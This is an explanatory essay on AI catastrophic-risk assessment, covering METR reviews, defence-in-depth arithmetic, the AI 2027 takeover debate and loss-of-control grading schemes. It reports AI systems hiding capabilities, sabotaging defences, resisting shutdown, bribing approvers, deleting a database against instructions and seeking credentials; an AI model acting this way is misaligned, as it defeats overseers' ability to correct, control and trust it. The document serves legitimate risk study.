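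METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, checked this argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

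The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its alignment training, which is meant to give models the right aims. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

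The last two doubts are serious. If Anthropic's methods would have produced a "low" rating whether the risk was low or moderate, the rating gives an outsider little reason to change their mind about the risk. Anyone who read only the public version would also have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

Like RAND, METR was reassured mainly by what AI could not do. But RAND pointed to obstacles that change slowly, such as the number of isolated communities, while METR relied on the limits of particular models in July 2026. Anthropic and its competitors are working as fast as they can to remove those limits, so the reassurance is temporary. Even for July, it could be weaker than it looks, because Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own analysis that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. If a model concealed its abilities, the main reason for calling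 the risk low would be unreliable.

METR has reached similar conclusions about a separate part of Anthropic's reports, which covers AI that automates research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models was very low, but found that Anthropic's February report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The reviewers would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if they had seen only its report, but they agreed because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field of research.

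For the August report, METR had much better access, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The threshold is supposed to give notice before the danger becomes serious, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. But it provides little warning if the company and its reviewers can't agree months later whether a model has crossed it.

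Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the underlying problem is scientific. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. A good result on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on the test. In her view, talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support. The auditors that Illinois now requires can check whether a company followed its own procedures. When they assess whether its models might cause a catastrophe, they will have little more to rely on than METR had, which was informed judgement about models that were already out of date.

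## Sorting risks by which line of defence fails

METR thought Anthropic's July models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. As models improve, safety will depend more on whether people can prevent a disaster, contain it once it starts, or survive it. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts risks by how they would get past each of these defences. The paper covers extinction from any cause and uses AI as one of five examples.

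### Three stages and three lines of defence

Most disasters come nowhere near killing everyone. To explain why, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide an extinction into three stages. First, a process has to cause a catastrophe. *Prevention* usually stops this, because people tend to abandon activities that hurt them. Second, the catastrophe has to become global. *Response* works against this, since people who recognise a threat may cooperate to contain it. Third, the global catastrophe has to kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. *Resilience* is humanity's ability to avoid that, and it depends a lot on geography, because some people live in isolation for months at a time or have several years' food in store.

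Each line of defence includes everything that affects its stage, even work done long beforehand. For example, a plan to close airports in a pandemic counts as response even if officials wrote it ten years earlier.

Every risk gets three labels, one for each line of defence it would have to get past. The *origin* label depends on how many people it takes to cause the harm, and on what they know and intend.

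| | Harm unforeseen | Harm foreseen but not intended | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | Unseen: a new technology with unknown dangers | Accident: a false alarm that starts a nuclear war | Malicious: extreme terrorism |
| Many people | Latent: asbestos, before anyone knew it was harmful | Commons: a failure to act together on global warming | Conflict: war or genocide |

The line between "few" and "many" falls between 100,000 and a million people. Risks that nobody causes, such as an asteroid strike, are *natural*. Korhonen, in *On extinction risk, commons risk, and "natural" disasters*, objects to this category, arguing that nature only creates hazards and human choices determine whether they become disasters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly agree, since they say any account of a natural risk has to explain why prevention failed.

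The label for *scaling* describes how the harm becomes global:

- A *large* risk is already global before anyone can react.
- A *leverage* risk grows in a few huge steps, usually through a system that people built to concentrate power or control, such as a nuclear chain of command.
- A *cascading* risk grows in many smaller steps, as an epidemic does. It normally leaves the most time for a response, unless the harm is hard to notice, spreads extremely fast or makes it harder for people to cooperate.

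The *endgame* is how the harm reaches the last survivors. A *ubiquity* risk is present everywhere people could live, and a *vector* risk travels with them, like a disease. In an *agency* risk, somebody or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Extinction can also come indirectly. A *habitat* risk ruins the environment people need. A *capability* risk removes something society needs in the long run, such as its ability to adapt, and might take thousands of years to end in extinction.

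| Example | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid causes a long winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and a nuclear winter follows | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear, and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
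| An AI learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the AI risk "unseen" because nobody in 2020 knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. AI companies now publish their own assessments of the danger, so "accident" fits better. If companies know the danger but continue because their rivals would, the problem also resembles a commons risk, although perhaps too few people are involved for it to count as one. The label matters because the remedies differ. Searching for unknown dangers helps with unseen risks, fail-safe designs and compulsory insurance help with accidents, and commons risks require cooperation between the parties.

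AI also belongs in more than one row. A group that used AI to plan a massacre would be a malicious risk. In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional story, an automated economy slowly takes over the farmland. This would be a latent or commons risk that cascades and ends by destroying people's habitat.

### Multiplying the three probabilities

The stages also give a way to calculate how likely a hazard is to cause extinction. Let *c* be the probability that it causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. The probability of extinction from that hazard is

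p = c × g × e

Take an unnamed hazard with invented numbers: a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, a 10% chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and a 5% chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Then

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three factors halves the total:

- better prevention: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005
- better response: 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0005
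- better resilience: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0005

The same absolute reduction has a larger effect on the total when the factor is smaller. Taking one percentage point off *c* lowers the total by 5%, while taking one point off *e* lowers it by 20%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor people can halve the most times with the money they have. A factor close to 100% is usually a poor target. The damage from a large asteroid impact, for example, would almost certainly be global whatever anyone did, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead of on response.

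Halving the same factor again usually costs more, because people take the easy measures first. Suppose the first halving costs $1 billion for resilience, $2 billion for response and $3 billion for prevention, and each further halving in the same line costs four times the previous one. Someone with $1 billion should spend it all on resilience. Someone with $6 billion could halve all three factors and cut the risk to an eighth, whereas spending only on resilience would cut it to a quarter. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend dividing a large budget, but not a small one, among all three lines.

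The formula is valid even if the three lines do not fail independently, because it multiplies conditional probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about a similar calculation. But each factor must be conditional on the earlier failures. Here *e* is the chance of extinction after prevention and response have already failed against this particular hazard, which may be much higher than the chance of extinction after a typical global catastrophe. The halving rule assumes that a measure changes only one factor.

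### When one cause weakens several lines

Some causes make every line weaker. If something doubled all three factors in the example, the risk would rise eightfold, to 0.8%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such causes *risk factors*. A regional war might never become global but could still destroy the cooperation that countries need to prevent or contain other disasters. Their historical example is aviation's deadliest accident, the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to Tenerife, and the congestion prevented pilots from keeping to separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

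A measure that strengthens one line can weaken another. Travel restrictions, for example, slow a pandemic but may also slow the research that would make the disease survivable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention such interactions but leave them out of their calculations. They also do not say whether money does more good spent on particular risks or on the underlying risk factors.

AI could become a risk factor if enough of society depends on it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. If power stations, hospitals and emergency services all relied on the same AI systems, one fault could both cause a disaster and disable the response. To avoid this kind of problem, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

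Safeguards within a single line can also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, the chance is one in ten, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as an unwillingness to accept worse performance for safety. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques would fail under the same conditions.

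All seven techniques belong to prevention, so *c* may be much higher than you would expect from the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prioritise techniques that fail for different reasons, even if each is less reliable on its own.

### What breaks, how it spreads and why nobody stops it

Governments could look for shared weaknesses with an earlier scheme by Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*. They cover disasters that could kill a significant portion of humanity, so an event can qualify even if billions survive. They describe each disaster in three ways:

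- *The critical systems it damages.* These range from the physical environment, ecosystems and the human body to technology and social systems such as health care and food supply.
- *How the damage spreads.* It may spread through natural processes that already operate worldwide, through networks that people have built, or by copying itself, as viruses and computer worms do.
- *Why people fail to prevent or limit it.* The reasons range from one person's misjudgement to badly run institutions and failures of international cooperation.

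Sorting disasters by what they damage groups together disasters with very different causes. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could each block enough sunlight to cause mass starvation, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help in all three. Someone who studied each danger separately might decide that such food was not worth developing.

Avin and colleagues include AI as a weapon among their eight example scenarios. They also describe a cyberattack that spreads through computer networks, shuts down health and security systems, and disrupts mines and power plants. Such an attack would damage the systems people need for a response. They say that food and health systems keep the population at its present size and also give humanity resilience, so an attack on them would weaken more than one line of defence in Cotton-Barratt's scheme.

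Avin and colleagues fill in a table of damaged systems and ways of spreading, but they leave out the reasons for failure. Including those would split each scenario into many, because a pandemic that began with a laboratory accident has different remedies from one that began because a country spent too little on monitoring animal diseases. Still, leaving them out is a loss, since a government can often change these reasons more easily than anything else about a disaster. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, the same Japanese authorities both promoted and supervised the nuclear industry.

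A table of systems and ways of spreading also has no place to record whether the cause of a risk is trying to defeat the people who oppose it. This matters much more for some kinds of AI than for a volcano.

### An adversary that adapts

Unlike an asteroid, a human or AI attacker can look for the shelters people have dug, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that an agency risk may therefore get past resilience more easily. The isolated communities that reassured RAND's researchers would be safer from a disease than from an opponent that knew where they were. The same attacker might already have defeated the response by hiding its actions, moving too fast for people to react or turning people against one another.

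An AI that could defeat response would therefore be more likely to defeat resilience too. Suppose a catastrophe has begun, and in nine cases out of ten the cause is an ordinary fault, which gets past response 10% of the time and past resilience 1% of the time. In the tenth case, the cause is an adversary that gets past each line 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented as well.) On average, response fails in 18% of cases and resilience would fail in 9.9%. Multiplying the two averages gives a chance of extinction of about 1.8%, but the correct figure is

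0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0819

or about 8.2%. The formula still holds, but *e* has to be 45.5% instead of 9.9%, because the adversary is behind half of the catastrophes that get past response. It also accounts for nearly all of the risk. Shelters that halved the failures of resilience after ordinary faults, but did nothing against the adversary, would lower the total only from 8.19% to 8.145%.

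*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others that includes an AI takeover, prompted a debate in July 2025 about whether an AI could defeat both lines of defence. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objected that the scenario gives the leading AI "godlike" powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if technology advanced that quickly, defenders would have much better technology too.

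Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular strategy, as long as a rival company with a trustworthy AI set up the defences. But he expected no such company to exist by then. A misaligned AI could use its lead to stop rivals from appearing, and a rival even six months behind would probably lose. The researcher Abram Demski added that all the best defensive technology in the scenario would come from the misaligned AIs, which could leave out any defence that would stop them, or build it badly.

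Tom Davidson, another participant, thought this would be risky for the AIs because a company could separately ask its AI and human experts for the fifty most promising defences. If the AI missed a very good idea, that would be some evidence of misalignment. Davidson admitted that a company probably would not go to so much trouble, and Kokotajlo doubted that it would help, because people would disagree about whether an omission was sinister or a reasonable difference of opinion. Davidson also thought a six-month lead would matter less if an AI needed years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover.

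Both sides' arguments depend on how far ahead the most capable AI is and whether anyone else has an AI they can trust. Response and resilience are most likely to fail together if one misaligned AI, or a group of cooperating ones, is far ahead of all others. Kokotajlo accepts that slower progress would leave more time to develop and deploy defences. Several trustworthy, similarly capable AIs would also make a joint failure less likely, but having several AI companies would not be enough if they all trained their models in similar ways and made the same mistakes.

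### The case for investing in resilience

An adversary that can beat every defence is only one of the dangers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad set of defences, of which aligning AI models is only one part, and say that resilience, "the most neglected component today", must become central. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available. Aligning one company's model does not protect anyone from a person who uses a different one.

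*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. It suggests also reducing the harm a given capability does once it has spread, by helping people avoid dangerous uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. The paper applies this approach to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control.

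The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses "resilience" more broadly than Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do. It divides resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. For cyberattacks, its examples include checking systems for weaknesses, isolating infected networks, restoring data from offline backups and reporting incidents so others can learn from them. Most of these would count as prevention or response in the 2020 scheme, because they would help keep a disaster from becoming global. A reader can therefore support resilience in the report's sense and still doubt that shelters are worth building.

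People who want more resilience also tend to expect AI to resemble earlier technologies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is like a separate species. In 2026, they and Bommasani called advanced AI transformative but expected the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. If they are right, institutions have time to strengthen their defences and an AI that could outwit all of them at once is a less pressing concern, but many of the same measures will come too late if Kokotajlo is right.

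Someone who shares Kokotajlo's fears still has reasons to fund resilience. An offline backup can work even if a company has trained its AI badly, so it meets Dung and Mai's test of failing for different reasons. It could also help against human criminals and AIs that escape before they can take over. It would do very little against an AI that already held effectively all power.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says incident response and resilience are especially important where prevention is difficult, and treats work on today's AI-assisted cyberattacks as preparation for the next generation of them. It also concedes that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, doubted that societies prepare even for dangers they can foresee. He asked why, if defensive AI normally kept ahead of harmful AI, nobody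 had already built one that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on whether these measures work against AI and took its examples from other kinds of disaster. One example shows why strengthening a single service may not be enough. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Defensive research can also help attackers, since a tool that finds software flaws can be used to repair or exploit them.

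Interest in resilience is growing. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that searches for "AI resilience" in the United Kingdom rose by 4,500% in a year, and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described the same sum as a pledge to several causes, including technical solutions to AI resilience, so it is unclear how much will go to the measures that Kapoor and colleagues want. If resilience is as neglected as they think, the first improvements may be cheap, which under Cotton-Barratt's rule is a good reason to start there. But nobody has measured how much any of this would lower *g* or *e* for a catastrophe that AI caused.

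## Apollo Research's grading of loss of control by severity and persistence

Most cases of loss of control would be much milder than an AI getting past every line of defence. An office assistant that ignores instructions and an AI that has taken over a country's power stations are both out of control in some sense, but anyone can switch off the assistant. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, divides such events into three grades in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The grade depends on an event's *severity*, which is how many people it affects and how badly, and its *persistence*, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt.

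### Competing definitions

Stix and colleagues thought governments needed to grade loss of control because nobody agreed on what it was. Officials with a loose definition might raise the alarm over trivial faults until people stopped listening, while those with no definition might miss the early signs of a serious case.

Two of the existing definitions of loss of control came out of long consultations with many experts. The EU's Code of Practice defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The two definitions can classify the same incident differently. Stix and colleagues discuss a case in which a coding AI wiped a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. This fits the EU's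 definition because nobody could reliably direct the AI at that moment, but it doesn't fit the Safety Report's because people regained control easily.

The rest of the EU definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and resistance to new goals. Other definitions differ more widely. The one in a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 covers any AI system that acts against its instructions. The definition in the Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 report, covers only an AI so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

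Stix and colleagues also complained that "no clear path" was ambiguous, because people might be able to regain control, but only with great difficulty and at enormous cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* removes this ambiguity by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this wording in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older phrase and explicitly includes cases where people give up control passively, without any AI working against them.

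### The three grades and the twelve scenarios

The Apollo team's grades are:

- *Deviation*: an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. The team puts the deleted database here, along with a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
- *Bounded loss of control*: an event that causes great damage or suffering and is hard to contain, but not impossible, though the cost may be high.
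- *Strict loss of control*: an event that is as severe as possible and permanent. The main example is human extinction.

They reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict grades.

To see what other researchers meant by "loss of control", Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works. They looked for scenarios that explained in detail how an AI could cause a particular outcome, and kept the 40 that fitted at least one of four published definitions of the term. Only 12 of these described the outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate its cost in dollars, and four of those 12 ended in human extinction.

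Apollo Research puts the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. This figure is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe. Nobody had put a number on that boundary, so its position on Apollo's graph is illustrative.

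They converted dollars into a score with the formula

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, slightly more than their estimate for extinction, scores 100. For the $1.4 billion threshold, the calculation is

100 × log10(1.4 × 10^9) / log10(5.5 × 10^14) = 100 × 9.146 / 14.740 ≈ 62

Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points, so the 38 points between the threshold and the top of the scale cover a nearly 400,000-fold increase in cost.

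| Outcome of the scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |
| A pandemic that kills about 30% of people | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| People shut down an automated economy and suffer decades of hardship | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
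| A security AI paralyses American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| Military AI systems draw the United States and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| Long blackouts in Europe and the United States | $2.3 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| An AI steals money and bribes people to approve its work | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |

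*Costs and grades are the Apollo team's. The scores follow from its formula.*

The security AI is an example of what the team means by "bounded". It locks administrators out of critical systems and treats their attempts to shut it down as threats, which severely slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

Many of the costs are very rough. For the security AI, Stix and colleagues scaled the damage from Hurricane Sandy and Hurricane Maria up to the whole United States, which gave $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion. The second figure is twenty times the first, but they are only nine points apart on the logarithmic scale, and both are far above the threshold. The formula therefore works well with imprecise estimates, and its problems come instead from measuring everything in money.

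### One estimate on both axes

All 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the second axis adds no information. Suppose an AI destroyed $500 billion of property in an hour and then stopped for good. This would be severe but hardly persistent, yet it would score 79 on both axes. A program that spread to millions of computers, slowed them slightly and proved impossible to remove would be persistent but hardly severe, and it too would get the same score on both axes.

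The team explains that most scenarios include little detail about how long the harm would last, and considers the two measures "quasi-equivalent" for these 12. It also cites evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more, but this doesn't show that an expensive disaster must have been a long one. Stix and colleagues recognise the problem, since the first question they list for future research is how to handle scenarios in which severity and persistence diverge.

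Persistence also differs from recoverability. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, and recovery to standing the fallen ones up again. A war might end in a week but leave a country in ruins for decades. Yet they describe strict loss of control as harm from which society could never recover, so the top grade depends on recoverability, which neither severity nor persistence is supposed to measure.

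### Putting a price on deaths

For extinction, the team averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and a 2004 estimate of $600 trillion by the legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000. At that value, $600 trillion implies 12 billion deaths, about 1.5 times the number of people alive. The team used the same $50,000 per life for the pandemic that kills about 30% of people.

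At $50,000 a life, 28,000 deaths would reach the $1.4 billion threshold. An accident that killed 20,000 people and damaged nothing else would score 61 and count as a deviation. The email assistant scores higher, at 66, because it increases Americans' medical bills. Stix and colleagues would surely not describe 20,000 deaths as an inconvenience, but their pricing method has this result. The American state laws on AI have a similar financial threshold, but they also count more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as catastrophic, regardless of financial damage.

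At a higher value per life, such as $10 million, 140 deaths would be enough to cross the threshold, but the deaths of all eight billion people would score 115 on a scale meant to end at 100.

The scale also barely separates killing 99% of people from killing everyone, which is the difference Parfit thought most important. With eight billion people at $50,000 each, the scores are 99.03 and 99.06. The strict grade does separate extinction from all other outcomes, but it does so by definition, without using the scores.

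Stix and colleagues accept that money "may not be the perfect proxy". They suggest that researchers could instead rate how badly an event affects each person's health on a scale from 0 to 1, or measure its effect on wellbeing. Either method would need a lot of work to suit AI scenarios. They also say none of their boundaries is exact.

Stix and colleagues based the lower boundary on the highest threshold in the Homeland Security assessment. For earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the department used a threshold of only $100 million. An AI that caused $500 million of damage to a power grid could therefore meet the government's standard for a national-level event and still be a deviation on the Apollo scale. Stix and colleagues used an American threshold because most of the scenarios they read seemed to take place in the United States, but a small country could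 lose most of its annual income without reaching it.

Apollo Research defends the boundary by pointing out that all 12 scenarios lie above it, and infers that researchers do not use "loss of control" for smaller events. This is weak evidence, because people who write about the dangers of advanced AI have little reason to describe minor incidents, such as an AI deleting some files. Apollo also could not estimate the cost of 28 of the 40 scenarios it found, and extinction may be overrepresented among the 12 because, as Apollo notes, its cost is unusually easy to estimate. A better argument for excluding small faults from the EU's definition is that the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant effect on the European market.

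### Disempowerment and the meaning of control

Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. But two of their four extinction scenarios come from Leonard Dung's and Joseph Carlsmith's arguments about permanent disempowerment. They assigned both the cost of extinction, because Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment and Carlsmith calls it "one salient route". A peaceful takeover that left people alive and the economy growing might have no cost to put into the formula. They list how to measure such cases as another question for future research.

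Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection, in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, that Stix and colleagues, like many others who write about loss of control, never define control. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, it matters whether people can still get the things they care about, such as food, not whether they can command a particular AI. A town might lose command of an AI but keep its food supply, or lose its food supply because of a faulty AI that never gained control of anything.

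Control in this sense comes in degrees and depends on whose goals are in question. After a disaster, people need to know what their society can still do, and a measure of control comes much closer to showing this than a dollar figure does. But it would make a poor alarm. Chin and colleagues accept that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

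### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues also describe a *state of vulnerability*, in which society is exposed to a bounded or strict loss of control because an AI already has enough access, authority and ability to cause one, or could acquire them by itself. Only a trigger is missing, which could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction in an AI with the right goals.

Apollo Research expects society to reach this state because companies and governments will get more out of AI if they trust it with more important work. Once society is in this state, Apollo thinks a loss of control would be very hard to avoid forever. Nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, so every deployment is "a roll of the dice".

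This argument needs an extra assumption, which is that the odds do not improve quickly. If each deployment had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 deployments would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

But if engineers learned enough to halve the risk with each new deployment, the total would never exceed 2%. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities and call their reasoning speculative. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that solving alignment would make AI safe, but it doesn't establish that disaster is nearly inevitable.

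Stix and colleagues' advice is sound even if loss of control is less likely than they fear. They recommend giving an AI only the access and permissions it needs for its task. An email assistant, for example, can answer messages without browsing the internet and tidy an inbox by archiving messages instead of deleting them. Such limits also make a harm less severe and easier to interrupt. They expect commercial pressure to weaken these limits over time, so they also want close monitoring and emergency plans.

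### Five warning levels

A grade based on final damage comes too late to serve as a warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a set of warning levels instead. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and borrowed their method from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs that an attack is coming. They track seven indicators:

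- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend
- drift, in which an AI gradually becomes less aligned while in use

There are five warning levels above a baseline of zero. An assessor does not have to find everything listed for a level.

| Level | Typical evidence |
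|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | No sign of any indicator |
| 1 (low) | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (medium) | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3 (high) | Consistent patterns across different uses; two or more indicators together; incidents becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 (severe) | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; deliberate concealment; measurable harm |
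| 5 (emergency) | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work, and people are suffering harm on a large scale |

Stix and colleagues grade single events. The levels proposed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues rate the evidence about AI in general, much as Britain's terrorism threat levels rate the danger of an attack, so Tkeshelashvili and colleagues could raise the level before anyone had lost money.

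The most important step is from level 3 to level 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma says the difference is whether people can still reverse the situation, which they can at level 3 but may start to lose the ability to do at level 4. However, the evidence listed for level 4 is mostly about how common, harmful and well hidden the incidents are. A widespread fault that injured people would fit level 4 even if the developer could fix it with an update the same day. An AI that escaped once, and that nobody could ever recapture, might begin as an isolated incident at level 2. If reversibility is what separates levels 3 and 4, the criteria should include it.

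Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reported signs of all seven indicators but took no formal position on the current level. In April 2026, Verma and Tkeshelashvili applied the indicators to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Some versions had searched for login credentials, which Verma and Tkeshelashvili matched to acquiring resources without permission. One had shut down more jobs than its user had asked, which they matched to goal misgeneralisation. They did not assign a warning level either. According to Anthropic, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

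### When to declare an emergency

In a July 2025 report on emergency preparedness, RAND researchers had already examined how governments would handle a loss of control. They found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. Governments relied largely on AI companies' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, although a model may behave differently in use than in testing. Openly available models are even harder to monitor because anyone can modify them. If an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed, attempts to contain it might fail.

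The RAND team recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommended that companies write and rehearse escalation procedures, and that governments consider requiring them to report incidents. The Apollo grades provide part of a definition but not a trigger for a response, since officials usually know how severe a disaster is only after it has happened. The warning levels are more useful as an incident unfolds, but they do not specify what anyone should do at each level.

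Gruetzemacher's scheme does link the type of incident to a response. It starts from the 2026 Safety Report's distinction between loss of control that is impossible to reverse and loss of control that is extremely costly to reverse. No response plan can help with the first, so the only remedy is to prepare society beforehand. For the second, responders should contain the AI, then remove the threat before relaxing the containment. The scheme grades severity separately, in three classes, so an incident can be severe and still manageable, which the Apollo graph cannot show.

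Whether people can regain control also depends on how well they have prepared. For example, if operators could physically cut the power to a data centre, they might be able to stop an otherwise unstoppable AI, though at great expense. Gruetzemacher argues that good preparation would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because they would expect the shutdown to do less harm.

He proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange, which interrupt the problem and allow a quick restart. For an adversarial AI, he proposes escalating measures that people authorise one at a time. In the worst cases, these include shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Responders would have to know which kind of incident they faced, but his scheme does not cover detection or verification. They might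 at first mistake the actions of an AI that was hiding its intentions for an accident, and a quick restart could give it a second chance.

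## Survival, civilisation and human influence as three separate endpoints

Apollo Research's dollar scale had no good place for a peaceful takeover in which people survive and the economy keeps growing. Instead of a single scale of damage, Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) use three permanent outcomes that they count as existential and call endpoints: human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment. The list resembles Ord's but replaces dystopia with disempowerment, so it clearly covers a future in which people are rich and healthy but powerless.

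Each endpoint excludes some outcomes that resemble it. A few thousand infertile survivors are not extinct, and whether they soon will be depends partly on their remaining medical technology. A civilisation can recover from collapse without restoring today's governments or machines. A country that lets AI run its hospitals has not lost its influence if people can still challenge the AI's decisions, change its objectives or replace it. Sienicki and Sienicki do not expect people to supervise every action the AI takes.

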